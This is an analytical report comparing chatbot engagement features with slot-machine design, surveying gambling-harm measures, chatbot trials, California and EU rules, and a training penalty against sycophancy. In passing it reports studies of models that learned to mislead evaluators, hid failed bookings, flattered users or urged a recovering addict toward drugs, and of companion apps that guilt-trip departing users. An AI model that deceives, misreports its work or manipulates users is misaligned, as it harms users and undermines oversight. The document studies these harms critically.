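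A chatbot's answer could work like a slot machine's near miss if it looks closer to correct than it is. Someone who thinks each new prompt has a 50% chance of fixing a program will expect to need about two more. If the real chance is 5%, the average is 20. *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* argues that programmers also have a false sense of control, because specifying what they want makes them feel more responsible for the result than they are. Clark and colleagues found that near misses increased the desire to play only when people had chosen their own symbol, and chat users similarly write their own prompts. The parallel is plausible, but there appears to be no experiment on whether almost-right answers keep people trying longer than obviously wrong ones that are just as likely to be fixed.

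Slot machine designers put blanks next to jackpot symbols to make losses look tempting. Nobody arranges a chat model's errors this way, but training could still make convincing wrong answers more common. A model that has learned to mislead evaluators, as in Wen and colleagues' study, might produce fewer answers that are obviously wrong and more that only look right.

### Closing offers of further help

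Unlike a slot machine, a chatbot has to wait for the user to read the answer and write another message, which is a natural opportunity to leave. An offer such as "Would you like me to turn this into a table?" makes that opportunity easier to miss, because the user only needs to type "yes".

Hiniker and colleagues found many follow-up offers in three studies, one of which examined the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults. They describe a "validate-inform-extend loop", in which the chatbot praises the question, answers it, and then suggests something else to do. Its suggestions included more ways to cook potatoes and a visual summary of information it had already given. They say this happens frequently with ChatGPT and Claude, but don't report how often it happens or how often people accept the suggestions.

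Joshi and colleagues compare closing offers to infinite scrolling on social media. They also show ChatGPT ending an answer with a teaser, a promise to reveal something "if you want". Teasers are harder to defend than ordinary offers. It makes sense to offer a table, since the user might not want one, but if information belongs in the answer, withholding it only gives the user a reason to send another message. The teaser resembles the "one more thing" message in a study by De Freitas and colleagues, which kept participants talking to a companion chatbot after they had said goodbye. Teasers might have less effect on people using an assistant for work.

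Extra material can also annoy people. Shi and colleagues included a scenario where a chatbot gives an overlong explanation of a simple programming error. Nineteen of the 34 participants found it manipulative, and one complained that it was "just wasting my time". Others took the length for thoroughness. An assistant that always offers more could therefore lengthen some sessions and shorten others. A company could easily test this by removing the offers for a random half of its users and measuring session length, return visits and whether people completed their tasks.

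### Memory and player tracking

The closest counterpart to a casino's player tracking is the usage data a chat company collects when it compares versions of a model, as OpenAI did before releasing HH. A chatbot's memory differs from player tracking because it changes the conversation itself, whereas a slot machine offers everyone the same game.

There is evidence that such changes can be harmful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short description of the user made models more likely to agree inappropriately, and Williams and colleagues' model used profiles to find the simulated users who would reward bad advice. Joshi and colleagues warn that a chatbot could reuse whatever persuasion had worked on a person before, or exploit moments when that person was vulnerable. They have no evidence that companies are exploiting such moments.

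Memory could also increase retention by giving users something to lose if they leave. Joshi and colleagues cite a researcher who lost two years of work in ChatGPT after turning off a data-sharing setting. Character.AI warned users on its account-deletion screen that they would lose "the love that we shared" along with their chats and memories. But memory also saves people from explaining their job or allergies every time, so if return visits rose after a company introduced it, that wouldn't show that anyone felt trapped.

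### Would changing the training remove these features?

Changing approval training would probably affect praise and agreement more than other features, because that training can amplify even a slight preference for them, whether a person or an AI judges the responses.

False reports of success have at least two causes. Williams and colleagues' model learned to hide failed bookings because simulated users rewarded it for this, and changing the reward should reduce that kind of false report. But a model can also invent a quotation because it is producing plausible text without checking a source. Fixing this requires better access to sources or training for accuracy, whether or not users rate the responses.

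Retraining a model wouldn't affect features of the interface, which a company can change separately. The companion app Replika gives people daily login rewards that they can spend on clothes or furniture for their companion. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* reports that another app, Cute AI, offered departing users a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". Joshi and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's reminder to take a break had a prominent black button for "Keep chatting", while the alternative was small text reading "This was helpful". Showing text word by word is also an interface choice, though it has the ordinary purpose of letting people start reading before the answer is complete.

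Chat models give answers that vary in quality or are almost right mainly because their ability is limited. Removing approval signals from training would not fix these problems, and might make them worse if those signals had helped the developer find real mistakes.

The origin of closing offers is harder to determine. A model could learn them from example answers or from raters' preferences, or a company could request them in the system prompt. Training on approval can also lead a model to say goodbye instead, as it did when Meta's model began saying "Bye!" too often. Some developers publish versions of a model from different stages of training. Researchers could ask each version the same questions, without a system prompt, and count the closing offers. If the offers became common only after preference-based fine-tuning, that would suggest approval was the cause.

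Joshi and colleagues note that dark patterns can emerge from a model's behavior without anyone intending them, but that differences between platforms suggest design choices still matter. Emergent behavior and design choices can also combine. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, optimizing for approval encouraged the model to flatter certain users and profiles helped it identify them, so removing either would have made the targeting harder.

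### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike gamblers, chat users don't stake money on each message. Someone with a flat subscription can't lose a paycheck overnight, as Mollie did at video poker, and has no losses to win back. This doesn't necessarily make chat easier to leave, because running out of money also forces gamblers to stop. Schüll's heaviest players valued winnings mainly as a way to buy more time in the machine zone, and a person seeking that state might find a machine without stakes even harder to leave.

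Some chat products also charge more as use increases. ChatGPT has shown people how many messages they have left with a better model and invited them to upgrade. One of Hiniker and colleagues' interviewees said arguments with a companion used up the free allowance "really quickly", after which it cost money to continue. These costs are usually still far smaller than a heavy gambler's losses, so the comparison remains weak for financial harm, although the reply works for lost time.

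A chat user may finish the day with a working program or a better understanding of a medical test, while slot machine players lose money on average however well they play. But a useful product can still be overused. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a visit can begin with items the user values and continue long after the items stop being valuable. Usefulness can also make overuse harder to recognize. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* describes people who asked endless questions and tried to convince themselves that they were being productive. These cases show how useful and compulsive use can coexist, but not how often they do. Cutting everyone's use would also cut use that helps people.

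Randomness is part of the slot-machine business model, whereas chat developers generally want fewer disappointing answers. A reward schedule can still affect behavior if nobody designed it. Pisklak and colleagues' pigeons would presumably have pecked just as persistently if a faulty machine had made the food arrive unpredictably. A company could also create a more habit-forming pattern by repeatedly choosing the version that brings people back. At Chai, however, selecting replies that people were less likely to reject improved retention. This suggests that a company that wanted more return visits would try to make its answers more reliable.

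Finally, chat results should become less variable as models improve, while slot-machine payouts will stay unpredictable. The strongest counterargument is that people give better models harder tasks. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result, it will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time. A model with one-tenth the error rate will do no better on a 1,000-step task. People who always work at the limit of what models can do may therefore face as much uncertainty as before, though each success will be worth more. Simple requests, such as for a spreadsheet formula, will take fewer attempts.

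## Which measures of gambling harm carry over to chat users?

Gambling researchers measure harm by questioning gamblers, looking for warning signs in records of play, and testing the games themselves. Chat researchers have begun to use the same methods, with mixed success, to find out whether chat features harm people.

### The Problem Gambling Severity Index

The usual questionnaire is the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), which its developers tested on more than 3,000 people in Canada. It has nine questions about the past 12 months. Health Survey for England's *Adults' health-related behaviours* explains that "never" scores 0, "sometimes" 1, "most of the time" 2 and "almost always" 3, so totals run from 0 to 27. A total of 1 or 2 indicates low risk, 3 to 7 moderate risk, and 8 or more problem gambling. People in the top group will have suffered consequences from their gambling and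 may have lost control of it.

People can reach a PGSI score of 8 in many ways. Someone who answers "sometimes" to eight questions gets the same score as someone who answers "almost always" to two and "most of the time" to a third. All questions also count equally, so occasionally feeling guilty adds as much as occasionally selling possessions to gamble. GambleAware (2022), a British charity, points out this equal weighting. Because the PGSI was not developed as a clinical tool, as GambleAware also notes, a high score is a warning sign rather than a diagnosis.

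About half of the questions would make sense for chat:

| The question asks whether the person has | Would it work for chat? |
|---|---|
| Bet more than they could afford to lose | Only if it asked about time |
| Needed bigger bets for the same excitement | Partly, as a need for longer sessions |
| Gone back to win back losses | No |
| Borrowed money or sold things to gamble | Rarely |
| Felt they might have a problem | Yes |
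| Faced criticism for their gambling | Yes |
| Had health problems from it, including stress | Yes |
| Had money problems from it | Rarely |
| Felt guilty about it | Yes |

Researchers could reuse the four questions that work for chat users, but not the cutoff of 8, which has a known meaning only for the full set of gambling questions.

### Why surveys disagree

In the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain*, 2.4% of adults, or about 1.3 million people, scored 8 or more in 2025. In the Health Survey for England, fewer than 1% did in 2024. The share of adults who scored at least 1 was 13.7% in the first survey and 5% in the second.

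Most people complete the Gambling Commission's survey online, after an invitation that mentions gambling. The health survey covers many topics, and people fill in the gambling questions themselves during an interviewer's visit. Sturgis and Kuha (2021), in *How survey mode affects estimates of the prevalence of gambling harm*, attributed the higher online figures to the people who answer online surveys, because they gamble online more and gamble more often.

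In a later experiment, reported in *Three Experiments on the Causes of Differences in Estimates of Gambling*, Sturgis, Kuha and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned members of a research panel to answer by phone or online. The share scoring at least 1 was 4.4 percentage points higher online, an increase of almost half. People apparently admit less to an interviewer, although only 2% of the online group thought they would have answered differently by phone. An invitation that mentioned gambling also attracted more gamblers.

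The researchers estimate that the two effects together add 5 to 6 percentage points to the share scoring at least 1. That explains only part of the 9.9-point gap between the Gambling Commission's 2023 survey and a face-to-face health survey from about the same time. The researchers analyzed only the share scoring at least 1, so the experiment doesn't show how much the method changes the number who score 8 or more.

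Survey results are more consistent about which products go with high scores than about how common harm is. Wardle (2026), in *GSGB*, compares the Gambling Commission's survey, which she works on, with earlier health surveys. Both link online casino games, online slots and slot machines to scores of 8 or more. A questionnaire can therefore help researchers compare products even if nobody knows the true rate of harm. A survey advertised as being about "AI addiction" will probably overstate how common the problem is, but researchers could still compare chatbots by asking their users the same questions in the same way.

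### Questionnaires about chatbot dependence

In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Seventeen came from China, and more than half surveyed college or university students. Many borrowed their questions from questionnaires about social media, smartphones or computers, and one took seven questions from a fast-food addiction scale.

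The questionnaires often mix loss of control with other things. One combines difficulty in stopping with statements such as "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". Someone who has simply switched from a search engine would score higher on the last statement. Another questionnaire has a "functional dependence" part that mostly measures trust in the model's answers, which can be a problem if the answers are wrong but isn't a loss of control.

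Dagnino and colleagues point out that most of the scales take their criteria from behavioral addictions such as gambling and gaming, which presupposes that problematic AI use has the same structure. A questionnaire that covers only the symptoms of gambling addiction can't show that chatbot use causes problems of a different kind.

Even a carefully built scale may not measure harm. Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2026), in *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence*, developed a scale of attachment to AI in five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. People got similar scores when they retook it, but those with higher scores tended to report more loneliness and social anxiety as well as greater well-being. A company that treated attachment as harm would count some people who seem to be doing well.

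### Is heavy chatbot use an addiction?

Some people describe their chatbot use as an addiction. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* reports that 197 of the 334 Reddit entries mentioned earlier described symptoms. In 109 of those 197, chatbots dominated the person's thoughts, and in 63, chatbot use interfered with other parts of life. In 45, the person had tried and failed to cut down, and in 38, they felt bad when they couldn't use a chatbot. One person kept deleting and reinstalling an app, and felt chest pain when doing anything else.

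These symptoms match a widely used model of behavioral addiction, except that they don't include tolerance, the need for more and more of the activity to get the same effect. But the match is partly a product of the method, because the researchers searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", kept only posts by people who said they had the problem, and sorted the symptoms using categories from earlier work on addiction. Their figures can't show how common the problem is among chatbot users.

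The analysis suggests looking for harm in role play and companionship. Of the 224 entries the researchers could classify, 125 concerned role play and 86 concerned a chatbot as a friend or partner. Only 13 concerned endlessly seeking information, the type most like ordinary use of a general assistant. The choice of forums may have affected this split.

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a more skeptical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues examined 12 studies of chatbots and social robots for signs that people had lost control of their use, let it crowd out other priorities or continued despite real harm. Relying on a chatbot for comfort would not be enough to count as addiction. They concluded that the studies do not establish a distinct behavioral addiction.

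This judgment about the evidence does not prove that nobody is addicted. The 12 studies are not a complete set, and some concern robots, so their findings reveal little about ChatGPT. But the review is right to require evidence of lost control. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role play, for example, users reacted with grief and anger, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens to withdrawal. People also grieve when a friend moves away, so distress at losing a chatbot does not by itself show addiction.

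### Warning signs in usage records

Questionnaires depend on memory and honesty, so gambling companies also look for markers of harm in their customers' records. Typical markers are very long sessions, play in the middle of the night, and signs of chasing losses, such as larger deposits or bets soon after a loss.

Chat companies can record the length and time of conversations just as easily, but these measures are harder to interpret. Someone who chats until 4 a.m. may be unable to stop, or may have a deadline. Session length is also becoming less informative, because a coding agent can work for hours after a single instruction while its user is asleep. Message counts are hard to compare because people may ask several questions in one written message but one at a time when speaking. There is also no good marker for chasing losses. The closest is probably repeatedly asking the same question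 for reassurance.

Researchers need to link patterns to harm to find out which ones are warning signs. *The association between gambling frequency and risk of harm* (Moore, 2026) does this for gambling by comparing the PGSI scores of 16,648 people with how often they gambled. A chat company could similarly invite a random sample of users to fill in a questionnaire and, with their permission, compare their answers with their records.

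Surveys that ask people to estimate their own use are a weaker substitute. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 404 people in which longer chatbot sessions were associated with more problematic use, and more problematic use was associated with more loneliness. Like any one-time survey, it can't show which came first.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic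 use.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier and spent less time with others, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. They also scored higher on dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how long to use it beyond five minutes a day. Someone who became lonelier during a bad month might have talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

The randomly assigned conditions are a better test of cause and effect. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text for the same amount of time. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, instead reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

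The original comparison was between people who spent the same amount of time, which is misleading if the version they used affected how long they stayed. Suppose the expressive voice gets everyone to talk for two minutes longer than text does. Someone who talked to it for six minutes would have used text for only four. Comparing that person with someone who used text for six minutes loses the benefit of random assignment, because the two differ in how much they want to chat.

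The version of ChatGPT did go with differences in time spent:

| Version | Average minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 |
| Expressive voice | 6.16 |

Listening is slower than reading, which may explain much of the gap between text and voice. The two voices are easier to compare with each other, and people spent 36 seconds (11%) longer per day with the expressive one. This suggests that a warmer manner can slightly prolong use, although the researchers created it with written instructions rather than by training on approval.

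The trial provides little evidence about heavy users. The average participant used ChatGPT for about two and a half hours in total over the four weeks, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. Dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. The trial also cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because every participant used it. Average loneliness and time spent with others both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain this.

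### Following companion users

The people most likely to have problems may be those who use chatbots for company. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026) examined the well-being of such users. Its main result was that people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being (Stanford HAI, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, 2026).

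We would expect this if companions made isolated people feel worse, but also if isolated people who already felt bad were the ones who sought support. The study's categories are also rough. The supplement to the published paper, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), shows that participants had to pick one primary use for character chatbots, such as productivity, entertainment or a social relationship. Someone who started for fun and became attached might reasonably have picked either of the last two.

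Studies that question the same people repeatedly can at least show what came first. In *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Hedrih (2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, published in Psychological Science. Lonelier people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company later, and people who did so tended to become lonelier. A simple version of the second comparison is:

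*later loneliness = a + b × earlier loneliness + c × earlier chatbot use*

If *c* is positive, people who used chatbots more became lonelier than others who started out equally lonely. This is better evidence than a single survey, but something else could still explain the result. A person whose marriage is slowly failing might turn to a chatbot in March and be lonelier in September, even if the chatbot had no effect.

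Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews with 18 active users whose emotional reliance on the companions seemed to deepen in stages, as it does in relationships between people. If that is typical, a four-week trial could end before the harm begins. The researchers caution that the effects depend heavily on context and that their findings do not settle whether relying on AI for emotional support is good or bad.

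### Testing the product

Regulators can examine a game before it harms anyone. In many places, an independent laboratory must first check that the game's random number generator works properly and that the game pays back the promised share of stakes. These checks show that a game is honest but not that people can stop playing it.

Other tools, including GamGard and AsTERiG, are designed to predict harm. They score a game on structural features such as its speed and combine the scores into an overall risk rating. The rating is only as reliable as the evidence for each feature, which is mixed even for near misses and speed. The rating is still useful for deciding which games to examine more closely.

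The nearest equivalents for chat models are benchmarks, sets of test conversations that researchers use to compare models. Those described in earlier sections gave these results:

| Behavior tested | Result | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate agreement | 0.2% to 48% of cases, across 14 models | Whether agreement changes what users believe or how long they stay |
| Manipulative patterns (DarkBench) | Roughly half of conversations, across 14 models | How often the patterns occur in ordinary use |
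| Attempts to delay a goodbye | 0% to 59% of replies, across six companion apps | Everything before the goodbye, and general assistants |
| Responses to people who feel addicted to chatbots | GPT-5 did poorly in 2025 | Newer models, and whether better responses help people cut down |

A low score on the first test is reassuring about only one behavior, much as a slow gambling game is reassuring only about speed of play. None of the tests measures harm to users, and their scores can't be combined into an overall risk rating because nobody knows how much each behavior contributes to overuse.

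Chat models are also harder to certify than slot machines. Dixon and colleagues could calculate every possible outcome of Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, but no laboratory could read every conversation a chat model might have. A model can behave differently once a company adds memory or new instructions, so a laboratory would have to test the finished product and retest it after each major update.

The most serious gap is in measuring harm that builds up slowly. *Position* argues that tests of single sessions tend to miss regret, hardened beliefs and growing reliance, which can come from many small nudges. A benchmark might correctly rate each of 200 supportive replies as harmless, even if together they persuaded someone to stop talking to their friends.

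### What can replace money?

Money gives gambling a common unit of harm. A loss of £500 means more to a poor person than to a rich one, but it is always a loss, and a company can add up its customers' losses exactly. Chat has no equivalent unit. Researchers can't measure harm by adding up hours of use, because a person might spend an hour with a chatbot learning French, doing their job or arguing with a character who plays their boyfriend.

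The Gambling Commission also asks questions that don't depend on money, including whether gambling has led to conflict, isolation, lies to family, poor work or the end of a relationship. In 2025, 5.9% of those who had gambled in the past year said they had lied to family at least occasionally, and 1.7% said a relationship had broken down. These questions would need almost no rewording for chat.

The survey also questions people close to a gambler, 4.8% of whom reported at least one severe consequence for themselves, most often a relationship breakdown. This approach may be even more useful for chat. People who mistake flattery for honest advice may not realize that a chatbot has made them harder to live with, but their partner might. But a partner could wrongly blame a chatbot for a marriage that was already in trouble, so researchers would still need to compare users of different versions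 of the chatbot.

### Asking again weeks later

Companies could improve their approval signals by asking users to rate a random sample of conversations right away, then asking them a few weeks later whether the answer had helped. Suppose 80% of people approve of version A's advice at first but only 60% do a month later, while approval of version B's advice falls from 74% to 68%. Version B would then rank higher after a month, even though A ranked higher at first.

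*Position* recommends measuring delayed outcomes such as regret, clarity and progress toward a person's goals. Like retention, these outcomes are hard to trace to a single reply, so delayed ratings are more practical for choosing between finished versions of a model than for training on individual replies.

Follow-up ratings have weaknesses too. People who had a bad experience may have left and may ignore the second request. Good advice can turn out badly through bad luck. The ratings of Claude conversations also suggested that a person who never learns that an answer was false will approve of it just as much a month later. For factual questions, a company would do better to check the answers than to ask users again.

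Asking users the same questions repeatedly could also separate liking from wanting. Addiction researchers make this distinction because people can crave something they no longer enjoy, as the heaviest gamblers Schüll describes often did. If users of a new version reported less enjoyment each week but a stronger urge to return, the company would have a warning it could not get from thumbs ratings or retention.

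### Keeping a holdout group

A company can test whether a change to its chatbot causes harm by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the old version for several months. It then compares their answers to questions about sleep, relationships and control over their use with the answers of users on the new version. This is a longer A/B test that measures harm instead of ratings and usage.

The groups must be large, because serious harm is probably rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

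*n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of people harmed under the old and new versions. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% takes about 43,000 people per group. The OpenAI and MIT trial had about 109 people in each of its nine conditions, so it had almost no chance of detecting an effect this small. If 500 million people used the new version, that rise would mean a million more people harmed.

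Only a company with a very large number of users can easily run such a test. It would have to keep surveying people who had stopped using the chatbot, because otherwise a version that drove its unhappiest users away would look safer than it was. The test also measures only the effects of differences between the versions, so if approval ratings shaped both equally, similar results would not be evidence about the effect of those ratings.

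### Heavy and vulnerable users

Just as researchers have estimated problem gamblers' share of spending, a chat company could calculate the share of use that comes from its heaviest 1% or 5% of users. But many of those users may be programmers at work. It would learn more by finding out how much use comes from people who say they want to cut down:

*share of unwanted use = their total minutes / everyone's total minutes*

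Suppose 5% of users want to cut down and average 60 minutes a day, while everyone else averages 10. That 5% would account for 24% of all use. If their share of use rose after an update, the company would have reason to suspect that its growth was coming from people who were losing control. Some of the time these people spend is wanted, so the figure would be more useful for comparing versions than for measuring total harm.

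Companies should also report results separately for people at higher risk of harm, such as those who are isolated or depressed. An average across all users would have hidden the harmful advice that Williams and colleagues' model gave to 2% of simulated users. Researchers need to record who is vulnerable before people try a new version, because using it may change who counts as lonely.

Collecting questionnaire answers carries a risk, because a model trained on approval could use them to find the people easiest to flatter. To reduce that risk, an outside research team could hold the answers and give the company only the results for each group.

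## Which safeguards carry over to chat models?

A gambling safeguard is worth copying if it worked for gambling and its chat version would act on the cause of the problem. Very few safeguards meet both conditions. The strongest evidence comes from Norway's removal of its slot machines, but hardly anyone proposes removing chatbots. Britain's rules were milder, and their effect on harm is unknown. Changing how developers train a model has no close counterpart in gambling, so it needs its own evidence.

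### Reminders and time limits

California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which it defines broadly enough that a general assistant may count as one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children*, 2025). The enacted text requires a company that knows a user is a minor to show a notice at least every three hours of continuous use, reminding the user that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break (LegiScan, *Bill Text*).

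New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires a notice every three hours. The notice goes to users of all ages but states only that they are not talking to a human. In draft rules published in December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a break reminder after two hours.

Few people will see a reminder that appears only after three hours. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) cites an estimate that the average Character.AI user spent about two hours a day on the service. Someone who spent those two hours in one sitting would stop an hour before the first reminder.

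Even when a reminder appears, it will probably have little effect. In the gambling study described earlier, the better of two pop-up messages ended only 1.39% of the sessions it interrupted. Telling people that a chatbot isn't human also seems unlikely to help those who already know this and still can't stop. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how the legally required notices or OpenAI's break reminders affect use.

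California has since passed a stricter law for children, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and its main duties begin on July 1, 2027. By default, companion chatbots will have to limit children under 18 to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these limits, and they stay in place if the child's account isn't linked to a parent's.

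These limits are closer to Norway's compulsory limits than to a pop-up message, and they would directly reduce time spent, whatever the reason for it. But Norway's card covered every machine in the country, while California's daily limit applies to each company separately, so a child who uses chatbots from three companies could chat for six hours a day. The limits also apply equally to a teenager who can't stop and one who is enjoying a long story.

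Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's special duties toward minors, including the three-hour reminder. That deletion has no delayed start date, and California laws normally take effect on the following January 1. In the first half of 2027, companies will apparently have no state duty to remind minors to take breaks, unless another law imposes one.

### The ban on unpredictable rewards that California dropped

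SB 243 originally would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent a companion chatbot from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", as slot machines do. The same clause covered "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported the bill partly because other digital products had long used "variable reward" mechanisms to increase engagement.

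The clause stayed in the bill until the amendments of September 4, 2025, six days before the Assembly passed the bill. The table compares that earlier version with the two laws California enacted.

| Subject | SB 243 in July 2025 | SB 243 as enacted | Adam's Law, for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable rewards | Reasonable steps to prevent them | No rule | No rule |
| Encouraging more use | Reasonable steps to prevent it | No rule | Reasonable measures against discouraging breaks or suggesting a need to return often |
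| Flattery | No rule | No rule | Reasonable measures against excessive praise or flattery |
| Reminders | Every three hours, for everyone | Every three hours, for known minors | Usage reminders, plus default time limits |
| Independent audits | Regular | None | Every two years, starting by 2029 |

Legislators gave no official reason for dropping the reward ban. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) lists several of the September changes, such as fewer notices and the loss of independent audits, but doesn't mention the ban. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support and named four amendments that had weakened the bill, but didn't include the removal of the ban.

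The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made the most direct objection on record, arguing that the clause restricted speech. Trade groups also opposed the bill, but their arguments quoted in the committee analyses concern its definitions, notices, audits and private lawsuits. EFF's objection is therefore the most likely published explanation, although private lobbying could have mattered more. *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots* quotes a defender of the narrower version, who said it "strikes the right balance of getting to the harms".

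The clause also didn't define a reward. A chat model's answers vary in quality without anyone planning it, so an unusually good answer might have counted as one. The clause's other half was even broader, since almost any improvement to a chatbot could encourage people to use it more. The Assembly committee's example was an unprompted "I miss you" message to an inactive user, which is manipulative but has little to do with a reward schedule.

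There is also little evidence that unpredictable rewards keep chat users coming back. At Chai, retention rose when the app chose replies that users were less likely to reject. A better target would have been rewards that companies deliberately design, such as the rare responses and unlockable personalities that *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots* attributes to companion apps. A regulator could check for these features almost as easily as Britain's regulator checks for autoplay, though researchers would still need to test how much they prolong use.

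### Rules against flattery and manipulation

Adam's Law instead lists specific behaviors. Companies that allow children to use a companion chatbot must take reasonable measures to stop it from expressing romantic interest, encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support, asking for purchases to maintain the relationship, or giving "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

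The rule against discouraging breaks would clearly cover the guilt-tripping farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, but it is less clear whether it covers the "one more thing" hook. If it doesn't, a company could comply by removing the guilt-tripping messages, which users already resent, and keeping the hook, which is the most effective message.

Deciding what counts as excessive praise will also be difficult. Shi and colleagues' participants split evenly over the exaggerated IQ praise, and judges and jurors may disagree just as much.

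Under a draft definition in an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a chatbot was sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". This definition is closer to the comparison with gambling, but proving that a chatbot met it would have been very hard, because researchers haven't established that flattery makes people chat for longer. The enacted wording avoids this problem by treating excessive flattery of a child as bad in itself.

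Two of the law's default settings are easier to check. Companies must turn off push notifications and "persistent conversational memory", which carries information from one conversation into the next, for children. Parents can turn both back on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests with user descriptions provide some experimental support for turning off memory. No one appears to have tested how notifications affect chat users.

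The European Union's AI Act applies to adults as well. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behavior in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers distortion that is only an effect of the technique, so a company can't escape it just by saying it meant no harm. But a regulator would have to show that the technique was purposefully manipulative, which is difficult when flattery emerges from training without anyone choosing it. Many small losses of time also might not count as significant harm.

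The California Assembly committee attributed sycophancy partly to reinforcement learning that favors pleasant short-term interactions. To illustrate the danger, it cited an experiment by Williams and colleagues in which a model encouraged a recovering addict named Pedro to take methamphetamine. The committee's analysis described the experiment as a test of a chatbot and did not mention that the researchers had trained the model on simulated user approval.

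Even so, neither California law directly restricts training on approval. The closest provision is a privacy rule in Adam's Law, which lets companies use a child's personal information only for a few purposes, such as providing or maintaining a service the child requested. This could prevent a company from training on children's ratings, but the company might argue that ratings stripped of names aren't personal information, or that training is part of maintaining the service.

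### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Developers can act on the cause directly by changing what they reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a user's false belief:

*corrected score = score − λ × agreement*

Agreement is 1 if the answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. If λ is too small, training will still make the model more agreeable. If it is too large, training will change the model more than it needs to. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is:

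*λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)*

As before, β measures how hard training pushes toward high scores. To find *m₁*, developers would average exp(β × score) over the starting model's answers that agree with the user. *m₀* is the same average over its answers that correct the user. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed.

In the earlier example about muscle turning into fat, every agreeing answer scored 0.20 higher than every correction. The formula gives a penalty of 0.20, which cancels that advantage. With β = 10, a model that agreed 30% of the time before training would still agree 30% of the time afterwards, rather than the 76% expected without the penalty. Other qualities that the reward model scores, such as clear writing, would still shape the answers.

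The formula also works for the harder example, in which most agreeing answers were tactful and a few were fawning. Agreeing answers scored lower on average than corrections in that example, so a developer who looked only at averages would see no need for a penalty. With β = 10, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.4, because strong training would favor the tactful answers.

However, the penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, so it doesn't change which kind of agreement training favors. In this example, the model would still agree 30% of the time, but tactful answers, which flatter more skillfully, would replace nearly all of the fawning ones.

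A separate penalty for every question would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all questions, which keeps agreement constant only on average. Suppose a model initially agrees with false beliefs half the time, and that agreeing answers score 0.3 higher on relationship questions and 0.1 higher on health questions. If both kinds of question are equally common and β is 10, a single penalty of 0.2 keeps average agreement at 50%, but agreement rises to 73% on relationship questions and falls to 27% on health questions.

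### Can developers detect agreement reliably?

To apply the penalty, a developer needs to know whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer endorses it. This is feasible for a factual claim about muscle and fat. It is much harder when someone asks whether their sister is being unreasonable, and flattery may do the most damage in conversations like that.

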